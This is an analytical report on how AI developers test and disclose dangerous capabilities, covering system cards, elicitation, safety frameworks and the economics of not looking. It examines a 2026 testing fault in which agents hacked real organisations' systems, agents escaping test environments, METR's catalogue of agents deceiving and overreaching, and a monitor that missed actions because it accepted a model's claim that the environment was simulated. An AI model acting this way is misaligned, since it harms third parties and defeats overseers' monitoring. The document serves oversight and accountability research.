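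Ho and Berg conclude that the tests weren't strong evidence that language models could help amateurs build bioweapons, but made this plausible enough that Anthropic was largely right to switch on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. More convincing evidence would require studies in which people do practical laboratory work with and without a model. Ho and Berg suggest that companies could run such studies about every six months, because doing one for every release might cost too much.

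Developers that were silent about testing in 2025 may still have tested their models, and several have since published more. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes the card for xAI's Grok 4.6 as the first extensive one for any Grok model. *Model Cards*, an online index by the same group, Free Systems, now includes cards from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Reports of dangerous capabilities in these companies' models may increase simply because the companies are publishing more.

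### Why longer cards don't prove harder searches

A card's length may not reflect how hard its developer looked. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards in September 2026. They report that the system cards average about 30,700 words and that Anthropic's are the longest. Dividing the total by 22 gives only about 21,600, so their average presumably leaves out some shorter documents. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, which is still below the reported average.

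Most of those words have little to do with searching for dangerous capabilities. The section on biological and chemical weapons takes up about 16 of the Mythos 5.1 card's more than 200 pages. Two longer sections, which add nothing to the account of weapons tests, cover the model's own welfare (27 pages) and general abilities such as coding (about 40 pages).

Companies also reuse text. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes from earlier versions in the Mythos 5.2 card's summary of the model's training. Some of the evidence is in other documents, which a word count of system cards would leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published separately in August, has long sections on how the company monitors its models and on what it might have missed.

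Ho and Berg noticed that the biology section in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those in its cards for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI may have tested less, or it may have run similar tests and written less about them, and it is hard to tell which from outside the company.

The number of tests isn't a much better measure of effort than the number of words. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test from future cards because it doubts that the results show whether the DNA would work in a real virus. This will lower its count, even though dropping a misleading test doesn't weaken the assessment. Rerunning an old test also takes less work than designing a new one, but each adds one to the count. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated test for Anthropic's higher biological threshold was the RNA task, which,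 as far as the reviewers knew, first appeared in a card in May.

Campsie and colleagues found that two releases can each include long tables of results but have few that can be cleanly compared. Sometimes the companies chose different tests, and sometimes they ran the same benchmark with different subsets of tasks, different software around the model or different amounts of reasoning. Longer system cards wouldn't solve this unless they described those choices.

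### Do the results support the companies' conclusions?

Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that companies usually failed to explain why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that it was only on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That conclusion may have been right, but OpenAI didn't explain how it followed from the scores or which scores would have led it to a different one. Google gave no human scores for comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold of concern without making clear which tests determined that judgment.

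His other complaint was weak elicitation, and he cited three cases in which someone had run the same or a very similar test better.

- On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older version. The difference between the two testers was ten times as large as the difference between the two models.
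- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they were bad, and that the public information is too thin for a systematic analysis, so the examples show that large errors happened but not how common they were. Anthropic had also warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, though it didn't explain why. In Meta's case, the stronger results still didn't amount to a dangerous capability, so the company's conclusion was still correct despite its faulty reasoning.

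Real users can often try again, and Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would pass this test about 65% of the time. Anthropic reasoned that somebody could probably raise a model's 10% success rate much higher.

Replies to Stein-Perlman's article were mixed. One commenter agreed about hacking, and reported that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws if the tester was skilled enough. Another defended high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as keeping track of a large project over a long time, so high scores exaggerate a model's usefulness and weak elicitation matters less. This commenter also criticised Anthropic for not explaining why it treated one of its two new models as potentially dangerous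 and the other as safe.

That defence is reasonable for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other, but it doesn't justify comparing scores between companies. If one developer's elicitation is weak and another's is strong, their scores will differ even if both tests exaggerate real-world usefulness by the same amount.

Stein-Perlman wasn't sure how much this mattered. He didn't expect the results to influence companies' decisions much in practice, whether the tests were good or bad.

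Newer system cards address some of the criticism. For nearly all of its automated biology tests, Anthropic now states in advance what result it would consider notable, such as the experts' average on the virology questions or the 75th percentile of human participants on the RNA task. OpenAI's 31% threshold for the virology questions serves the same purpose. Mythos 5.1 passed several of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic accepts that the model may be able to help significantly with known weapons.

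The decision about the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, still depends on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 stayed below it because the model had few original ideas, had poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. These reasons are good and more specific than any Stein-Perlman found in 2025, but they come from people's impressions during the exercises, so they depend on who those people were and how long they spent. Mowshowitz agreed with the equivalent decision for Mythos 5.2 but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what sort of higher score would have changed it.

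### What companies promise about elicitation

Developers also make promises about testing in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion was whether a company's elicitation would match the efforts of likely attackers. OpenAI scored highest, at 90%, because it described several strategies in some depth. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%; Google DeepMind, Meta and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%; and Amazon scored 25%. The other five, including xAI and Nvidia, scored zero.

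The order changes when other testing commitments count too. SaferAI also looked at the testing frequency companies commit to, whether they allow for later improvements to a model, and whether outsiders check the test plans or repeat the tests. Anthropic got full marks for frequency because it commits to testing at fixed intervals and whenever training compute has grown by a set amount, while OpenAI got zero. With SaferAI's weights, Anthropic scores 64% for the whole group of criteria, OpenAI about 36%, Google DeepMind about 24%, Meta 20% and xAI less than 2%.

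These ratings are of documents, and SaferAI warns that a company with few public commitments may have strong internal processes, while one with good commitments may not keep them. OpenAI scored 90%, but Stein-Perlman still criticised it, along with Anthropic, for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks. The policies also change, and Anthropic released a new version of its policy after SaferAI had done the scoring. A high rating is a reason to expect careful elicitation, but confirming it requires the record of a test.

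One of SaferAI's criteria covers testing effort directly. To get full marks for open-ended searches for unknown risks, a company has to describe its testers' expertise and the resources, time and access they will have, and explain why these are adequate. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for either its own teams or outside ones. The criterion applies to policies written in advance, but the same details would be even more useful in a system card, where they would describe a search that had taken place.

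Security concerns can't explain most of the missing information. Companies have good reason to withhold the details of some biology tests, because describing what the model got right could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this, but note that cards also leave out harmless facts, such as who probed the model and which elicitation methods they used. Publishing the number of testers, their hours, the attempts per task and the token limit wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic already publishes the number of attempts and the token limit for the RNA task.

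## What happened when one fault affected four developers?

Readers of system cards can rarely tell whether a developer had nothing to report or hadn't looked. A fault that became known in July 2026 makes the difference easier to see because it affected four developers, who disclosed it in very different ways.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on its token experiments, also runs hacking tests for developers before they release a model. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on another machine in a simulated network. Some of the simulated networks had an internet connection by mistake. While trying to solve the exercises, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations.

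### Four disclosures over seven weeks

An unrelated event led to the discovery. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI ran that test in its own research environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the news prompted Anthropic to start checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. It found three incidents the next day and told Irregular about them on 27 July.

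Irregular then reviewed its logs and found that other customers' models had done something similar. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the fictional target company had the same name as a real web domain, so some models targeted the real domain. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July.

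| Developer | When the incidents happened | When it learned of them | When it made them public | Incidents made public | Records it says it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 (one); April or later (three) | 24 July, from its own search; August for the January case | 30 July (three); 9 September (one more) | 4 | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts |
| OpenAI | No date found | Late July, according to Irregular | 4 August | At least 1 | None found |
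| Meta | No date found | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | 1 | None found |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | 3 | None found |

The date for OpenAI comes from a CNBC report relayed by 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). The article also reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. The date of Meta's statement comes from a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The date for Anthropic's fourth incident comes from Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to Irregular.

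Anyone counting incidents by developer in August would have found none for Google. On 5 August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called Meta's case the third of its kind in recent weeks. On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported the same day that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected other customers.

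Irregular's account, which Effort dates to 14 August, would have misled a careful reader further. Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the three companies already in the news were the only ones affected. Google had by then known about its incidents for about two weeks and had not commented. Effort's article of 14 September still named only three developers.

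Google confirmed its incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had felt they did not require public disclosure. Google had some grounds for this view. The fault was Irregular's, the affected companies knew about the incidents, and Google said that its model had done no damage and had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). But Meta and OpenAI could also have blamed Irregular, and they disclosed their cases within about a week. By the end of July all four developers knew that their models had reached real systems, so Google's count in August was zero because it had decided not to publish.

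### What Anthropic found at each step

Anthropic published by far the most detail about its search, which had three stages.

In July the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Because there were so many runs and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records. The search found three incidents across six runs.

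In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the first search had missed. These runs had also had internet access, and scanning them revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

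Nobody seems to have noticed anything until Anthropic looked. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July hadn't spotted the activity either. Anthropic's public count went from zero to three in nine days, although its models had not changed. The search also raised other companies' counts, because Irregular checked its logs after hearing from Anthropic. Meta's and Google's findings therefore depended partly on a competitor's effort.

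The results also show that which transcripts a developer searches can matter much more than how many. The first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. A later search was about 3,400 times as large and should have found more than 10,000 incidents if they had been equally common everywhere. It found four, all in hacking tests that the same contractor had built. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had searched 100 million transcripts of ordinary coding work and found nothing, even if its hacking tests contained several serious incidents.

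Anthropic's pre-release tests had the same weakness. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its intended limits. Its existing tests had revealed milder forms of the same behaviour, but had not indicated that anything this severe was likely.

The large search is good evidence, but not proof, that Anthropic's records don't contain many more incidents like these. Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the method, but four is a small number. A reviewer that caught only half of such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Automated review can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. When Anthropic tried one of its other monitors on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because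 it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### How many incidents were there?

People can count the same incidents differently. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the public had mistaken one problem at one supplier for several separate breakouts. Irregular also describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue and traces it to a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular's account deals mainly with the test whose fictional company shared a name with a real domain, so it may not cover everything Anthropic found.

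The two developers with the most incidents also counted them differently. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident, while Google's three incidents were three runs against three companies. Anthropic's total is therefore four incidents or seven runs, while Google's is three by either count.

The total also depends on what each disclosure covers. Separate incidents occurred in AISI's own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. OpenAI described its AISI case in the same post as its Irregular case, whereas Anthropic left its AISI case out of the four. A total based on the two companies' posts would therefore include the AISI case for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

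Companies can also disagree about what an incident shows. Google told reporters that it did not consider Gemini's behaviour to be misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic took much the same position in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers studied the models' reasoning and internal activity and reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see whether the models would act differently. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task. A list of misalignment incidents compiled from company statements would therefore include several from Anthropic and none from Google.

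Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. That difference might be genuine, but three Gemini runs are too few to show how the model usually behaves. An internal Anthropic model also stopped, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic now thinks that the good outcome may have been luck. Google would need a similar investigation to find out whether the same is true of Gemini.

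### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a longer list. It collects 44 cases in which an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR gathered them for a report on risks in February and March 2026 and has said it will add new ones. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In 25 cases the agent both deceived and overreached.

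| Where the incidents came from | Number | How they got onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every case with enough detail |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 | The same search |
| Companies, anonymously | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

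Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24 public cases, and OpenAI's blog post accounts for the other three. None came from Google, Meta or any other developer. Ranking developers by these counts would make Anthropic's models look the worst behaved by a wide margin and Google's among the best.

But METR could include an incident only if a company had noticed it, decided to publish it and described it in enough detail. Anthropic's long system cards contain the kind of individual accounts that METR needed. If Anthropic had published only percentages, its public total would have been close to zero, even with the same models. A developer that publishes nothing about its agents' behaviour can't appear in this part of the list.

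Comparing models from the same developer is only a little safer. Of Anthropic's 21 cases, 13 involved Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may also have watched it more closely, used it for longer tasks or written more about it. The catalogue doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate cases per task.

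The 18 incidents from METR's own tests avoid the problem of companies deciding what to publish, but METR chose them for their interest after finding more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. They illustrate what agents do, not how often any company's models do it. The two anonymous cases can't be assigned to a developer.

Selection also affects what the catalogue shows about severity. METR reports that no agent took effective steps to disable its monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up on the list. METR acknowledges it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. The catalogue is useful for learning what kinds of misbehaviour occur and how much oversight is needed to stop them, which is mostly what METR uses it for.

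### Counts and rates

The tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reported in September outnumber the handful of cases at Irregular mostly because Mills' sources used a broader definition. They counted any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some of these steps occurred in tests where the company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

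The number of runs also matters. According to the same sources, Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour adds up to a large total. Suppose one developer makes a million runs and its model misbehaves in 1% of them, while another makes 50,000 runs and its model misbehaves in 4%. The first developer will have 10,000 incidents and the second 2,000, even though the first developer's model is only a quarter as likely to misbehave on each run.

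Rates correct for the number of runs, but they are comparable only if the runs are similar. Mills cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Those runs were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't solve the task without escaping. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The first rate is at least 150 times the second, but that doesn't make Opus 5.5 that much more dangerous than the models in Irregular's tests, because those models could reach a legitimate target in almost all of the simulations.

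Anthropic's rate of six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the denominator may include runs in which Claude had no internet access. It counts the runs in which Anthropic believed at the time that Claude could have had access. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the model had a working connection and was struggling to reach its proper target, but Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

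After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of the situations and ran several models through them. In the simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the seven runs in the real incidents and Mythos 5 for only one, which shows that a simple count can be badly misleading even within one company.

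These rates also depend on the test. In a different simulation, where models working on coding tasks could try to escape their environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But in the capture-the-flag runs, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Sonnet 4.6 did (33% against 27%). Anthropic warns against using the results for a fine-grained ranking, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and partly because models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. Still, the large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models on the capture-the-flag exercise is better evidence about their behaviour than the number of incidents is.

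Irregular's claim that its incidents revealed nothing notable about any particular model is therefore only partly right. Irregular argues that the real domain had such poor security that most advanced models could have broken in, which is a fair point about ability. But Anthropic's models differed considerably in their propensity to attack a system that might be real.

Counts can also create false trends over time. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents while introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A month later it disclosed another four, including two it rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On a chart by disclosure date, OpenAI's models would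 appear to have become much worse in the autumn. A chart by the date incidents happened would move at least the two critical ones back several months, and would keep changing as the company worked through its records.

### Unequal exposure

The Irregular case shows clearly how developers differed in what they published. The same fault affected four companies, and all four knew about their incidents by the end of July, but their public records differ. The case can't show how the underlying numbers of incidents would have compared if every developer had searched equally hard, because their exposure to the fault also differed.

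Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, but it hasn't said how many it ran for each customer in the faulty environments. That number matters a lot when incidents are this rare. Suppose two developers have identical models that reach a real system in one of every 10,000 simulations on average. The developer that commissions 5,000 simulations has about a 39% chance of at least one incident, while the one that commissions 50,000 has a chance of over 99%.

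Larger token budgets give a better measure of hacking ability, but they also give the model more time to cause an incident. The incidents usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A developer that had set a low token limit to save money might have ended its runs before the model had exhausted the intended routes and tried others.

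The developers may not have used the same tests, either. Anthropic found incidents in several scenarios, and it isn't clear whether the other three companies' models attempted all of them. Even if they did, Irregular may not have reviewed their logs as thoroughly as Anthropic reviewed its own. A source told Axios that developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so the set-up may have varied between customers even for the same scenario.

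A company that never hired Irregular was not exposed to this fault. It may have used a better contractor or run safer tests of its own. But it may also have done very little testing for dangerous hacking abilities, and then its clean record would result from neglect, which a clean record is supposed to rule out.

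## Why might a developer avoid looking, or exaggerate what it finds?

A developer that tests lightly saves money on testing. It also avoids the costs that a bad result would bring, which can be much larger.

### What a finding costs

Under a typical safety framework, a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards before release. Building them takes engineers' time and can delay a launch while rivals sell their own models. The safeguards may also block some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. A finding also leaves a written record that the company knew about a danger, which a court or regulator may later ask to see, and publishing it may attract investigators' attention.

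Disclosing an incident can quickly bring regulatory scrutiny, as the European Commission's response to the summer's hacking incidents shows. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies, two days after Anthropic's disclosure and eleven after OpenAI's. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

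On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission might not win such a case, because the AI Act exempts research and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

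Press reports of the inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Meta and Google had also disclosed incidents by the time the requests went out. Google is the closest comparison with Anthropic, because both companies' incidents came from the same contractor's faulty tests. However, Anthropic disclosed its first cases within a week, while Google took about seven weeks.

The Commission may have good reasons for treating the developers differently. Google said its model had stopped when it recognised that its targets were real, Meta reported only one incident, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face started in OpenAI's own research environment. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, and the answer may differ between developers. It may also have contacted Google and Meta privately. But another developer could easily conclude from the public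 record that it is safer to disclose late and blame a supplier.

### The economics of not wanting to know

Economists have studied this problem in other industries for decades. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared sellers who must disclose what they learn about their goods with sellers who may keep quiet. Those who may keep quiet have more reason to investigate, because they can advertise good findings and hide bad ones. Shavell thought they would investigate too much, since some of what they learn is of no use to society, and he favoured requiring sellers to disclose what they learn.

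Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a less tidy conclusion about dangerous products. In their model, a firm doesn't know how much harm, h, its product will cause, but can pay to find out. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when customers believe the harm is h. The greater the harm, the lower the profit. If the law requires the firm to disclose what it learns, finding out is worth

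E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

This is the firm's average profit when customers know the truth, minus its profit when they assume average harm. If the firm may keep quiet, finding out is worth

E[max(π(h), π(s))] − π(s)

where s is the harm that customers assume when a firm says nothing. The second amount is larger, because the firm can hide the results that would hurt it most. A duty to disclose therefore gets more information out of each test but leads to fewer tests, and either rule can turn out better for society.

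Customers in this model know that silence may hide bad news, and they buy less from silent firms. But firms with bad news can still stay silent, because customers can't rule out that they never ran the test. Without that excuse, a firm with mildly bad news would speak up to keep customers from assuming the worst. AI developers have the same excuse as long as their system cards say little about how hard they looked, and they would lose it if they published their testers' hours and attempts.

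The market probably rewards testing less in AI than the model implies. In the model, the harm falls on customers, who will pay more for a safer product. The victims of a biological weapon or a hacked network would mostly be other people, so customers have less reason to care. AI developers also know a lot about their AI systems before they run any particular test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, find that when owners start out better informed than buyers, a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient.

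Legal penalties can discourage testing even when the law doesn't require disclosure. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) studies firms that are liable for their employees' crimes however carefully they supervise them. Monitoring deters some crimes but also produces evidence of the rest. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which a firm is fined F for each detected offence. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of 1/5, so the firm expects to pay F. With monitoring, only three break the law but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring less attractive because the difference in expected fines grows with F.

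The result depends on the numbers. In a second version, monitoring reduces the offences to two and raises the probability of detection only to 1/3. The firm then expects to pay two-thirds of F. Some monitoring may therefore be worthwhile, but the firm saves only a third of F by preventing three offences.

An AI developer that reviews its models' transcripts is in much the same position. If each known incident carried a fixed fine, Anthropic would have paid for every incident its own search found, while a developer that had the same incidents but never looked would have paid nothing.

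In Arlen's model the firm worries about what its employees are doing. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, consider a firm that doesn't know whether its own operations break the rules, which is closer to the position of a developer with an untested model. In their example, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors reported this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered on its own.

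In their model, firms investigate too little for two reasons. First, an investigation may find harms that would cost more to fix than the damage they do. The firm won't fix these, but having found them makes it more likely to be fined for them. Second, the firm gains less than society does from fixing the other harms. Fixing one spares the firm only the fine it could have expected if it had never looked, which is small because the regulator would probably have missed the harm.

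Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms more heavily if they didn't investigate, but they admit that a regulator usually can't observe how hard a firm looked. Punishing concealment more severely may not work either. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017) finds that sellers can disclose less often when the damages for hiding information go up. The damages in Dye's model go to the buyer, so the result may not apply to government fines.

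Some evidence from environmental law suggests that firms are more willing to report minor problems than serious ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for violations that firms find, report and correct themselves. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used this policy with 551 that had been caught breaking the rules without using it. Companies tended to use the policy for violations of reporting requirements rather than for more serious emissions or permit violations. If AI developers behave similarly, the minor problems in a system card are a poor guide to whether serious ones exist.

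### A developer deciding whether to test

Suppose a developer is considering one more test before releasing a model, and makes the following assumptions.

- There is a 20% chance that the model has a certain dangerous capability. The test costs $2 million and always gives the right answer.
- If the test finds the capability and the developer acts on it, safeguards and delay will cost $60 million.
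- A clean result will bring in $5 million in extra profit.
- If the model has the capability and the developer releases it without safeguards, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will expose the problem, which would cost the developer $150 million.

| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.2 × 0.1 × 150 | $3 million |
| Test, and publish and act on any result | 2 + 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 5 | $10 million |
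| Test, and hide a bad result | 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 150 − 0.8 × 5 | $1 million |

A developer that has to publish and act on what it finds would rather not test. If it can hide a bad result, testing becomes its best option, but the public hears about the test only when the result is good. Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure has the same limitation, because the benefit comes from firms sharing good news more often.

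The chance of exposure matters most. If it were above one in three, or if safeguards and delay cost less than $25 million, the developer would do better to test and act on the result than not to test. If outsiders could prove that the developer had known about the problem, and this raised the cost of exposure above $250 million, hiding a bad result would become more expensive than not testing.

The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If releasing the model with the capability and no safeguards would do $500 million of damage to others, skipping the test exposes them to an expected loss of $100 million. Skipping it saves the developer $7 million compared with testing and acting on the result.

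Real developers have promised to run certain tests, and many of their employees care about more than money. The example therefore applies best to optional work, such as another week of expert probing, a larger token budget or a search through old transcripts.

### The charge that developers advertise danger

Many critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful. The charge became common after Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) observed that promoting awe of its technology is good for Anthropic's business. In *The AI Mythos*, written for the media watchdog FAIR, Naureckas (2026) cites the journalist Brian Phillips, who argues that calling a product too dangerous to release is an old tactic in the AI industry. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls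 the practice "doom trolling" and imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on how its trucks might burst into flames.

Others think the claims are aimed at investors. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published its claims about Mythos Preview without releasing the model because the model wasn't ready and the company wanted to build excitement before selling shares to the public.

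A frightening result can also support a case for regulation, and large developers may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Some critics suspect that companies want to avoid regulation instead. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that executives' talk of danger helps to hold off regulation and gives big companies more control over the technology. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) says that the tobacco industry responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on the evidence, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks.

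Most of this evidence is about motive and past behaviour. It shows that companies can gain from sounding alarming, but a company can profit from a true warning. Newport's comparison with Ford is also weaker than it looks, because nobody wants a truck that catches fire, while a model that can break into computers is useful to people who protect them. Developers therefore have a reason to boast about hacking ability, but their claims may be accurate.

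Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. Its defenders add that the company gave up revenue by not selling the model widely, which would be an expensive way to advertise. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that one estimate of the lost revenue, hundreds of billions of dollars, came without an explanation, and that revenue is a poor measure of value while AI companies subsidise their customers' usage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that developers work with new models weeks before the public does, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't yet see. This is a fair defence of a warning's timing, but it also means that outsiders can't check the warning when it matters most.

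### What the companies have done

Neither account fits all of the companies' behaviour. Anthropic searched its old test runs and then widened the search to hundreds of millions of transcripts, which it would not have done if developers always avoided bad news. It had a selfish reason to look, because any of the affected organisations might have noticed the intrusions, and in the example above a higher chance of exposure can make testing the better choice. But fear of exposure doesn't explain the scale of the later search very well. OpenAI also disclosed ten more incidents in September and October, when the Commission was already asking questions, although a company under scrutiny may have less to lose from another disclosure.

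Google said nothing about its incidents until a newspaper reported them, which fits the avoidance account better. This is also evidence against a simple version of the advertising charge, because Google would have had no reason to wait if a model that hacks real companies were good publicity. Few customers want a model that attacks the wrong target, even if they may want one that can hack.

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview are a better test of the charge that developers exaggerate their findings as advertising, because outsiders have checked some of them. Epoch AI confirmed a jump in the model's ability to write exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings for only 62.4% of the flaws they checked. The early publicity was therefore exaggerated in some respects, but Anthropic didn't invent the central result,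 and it published the 62.4% figure itself.

Thresholds can create both incentives at once, because a developer that describes its model as close to a dangerous level gets attention without having to pay for safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI said o3 was only on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It may have been sincere, and the tests may have been too easy to justify a stronger conclusion, but a company that cared about both publicity and costs would also want its model to be placed just below the threshold.

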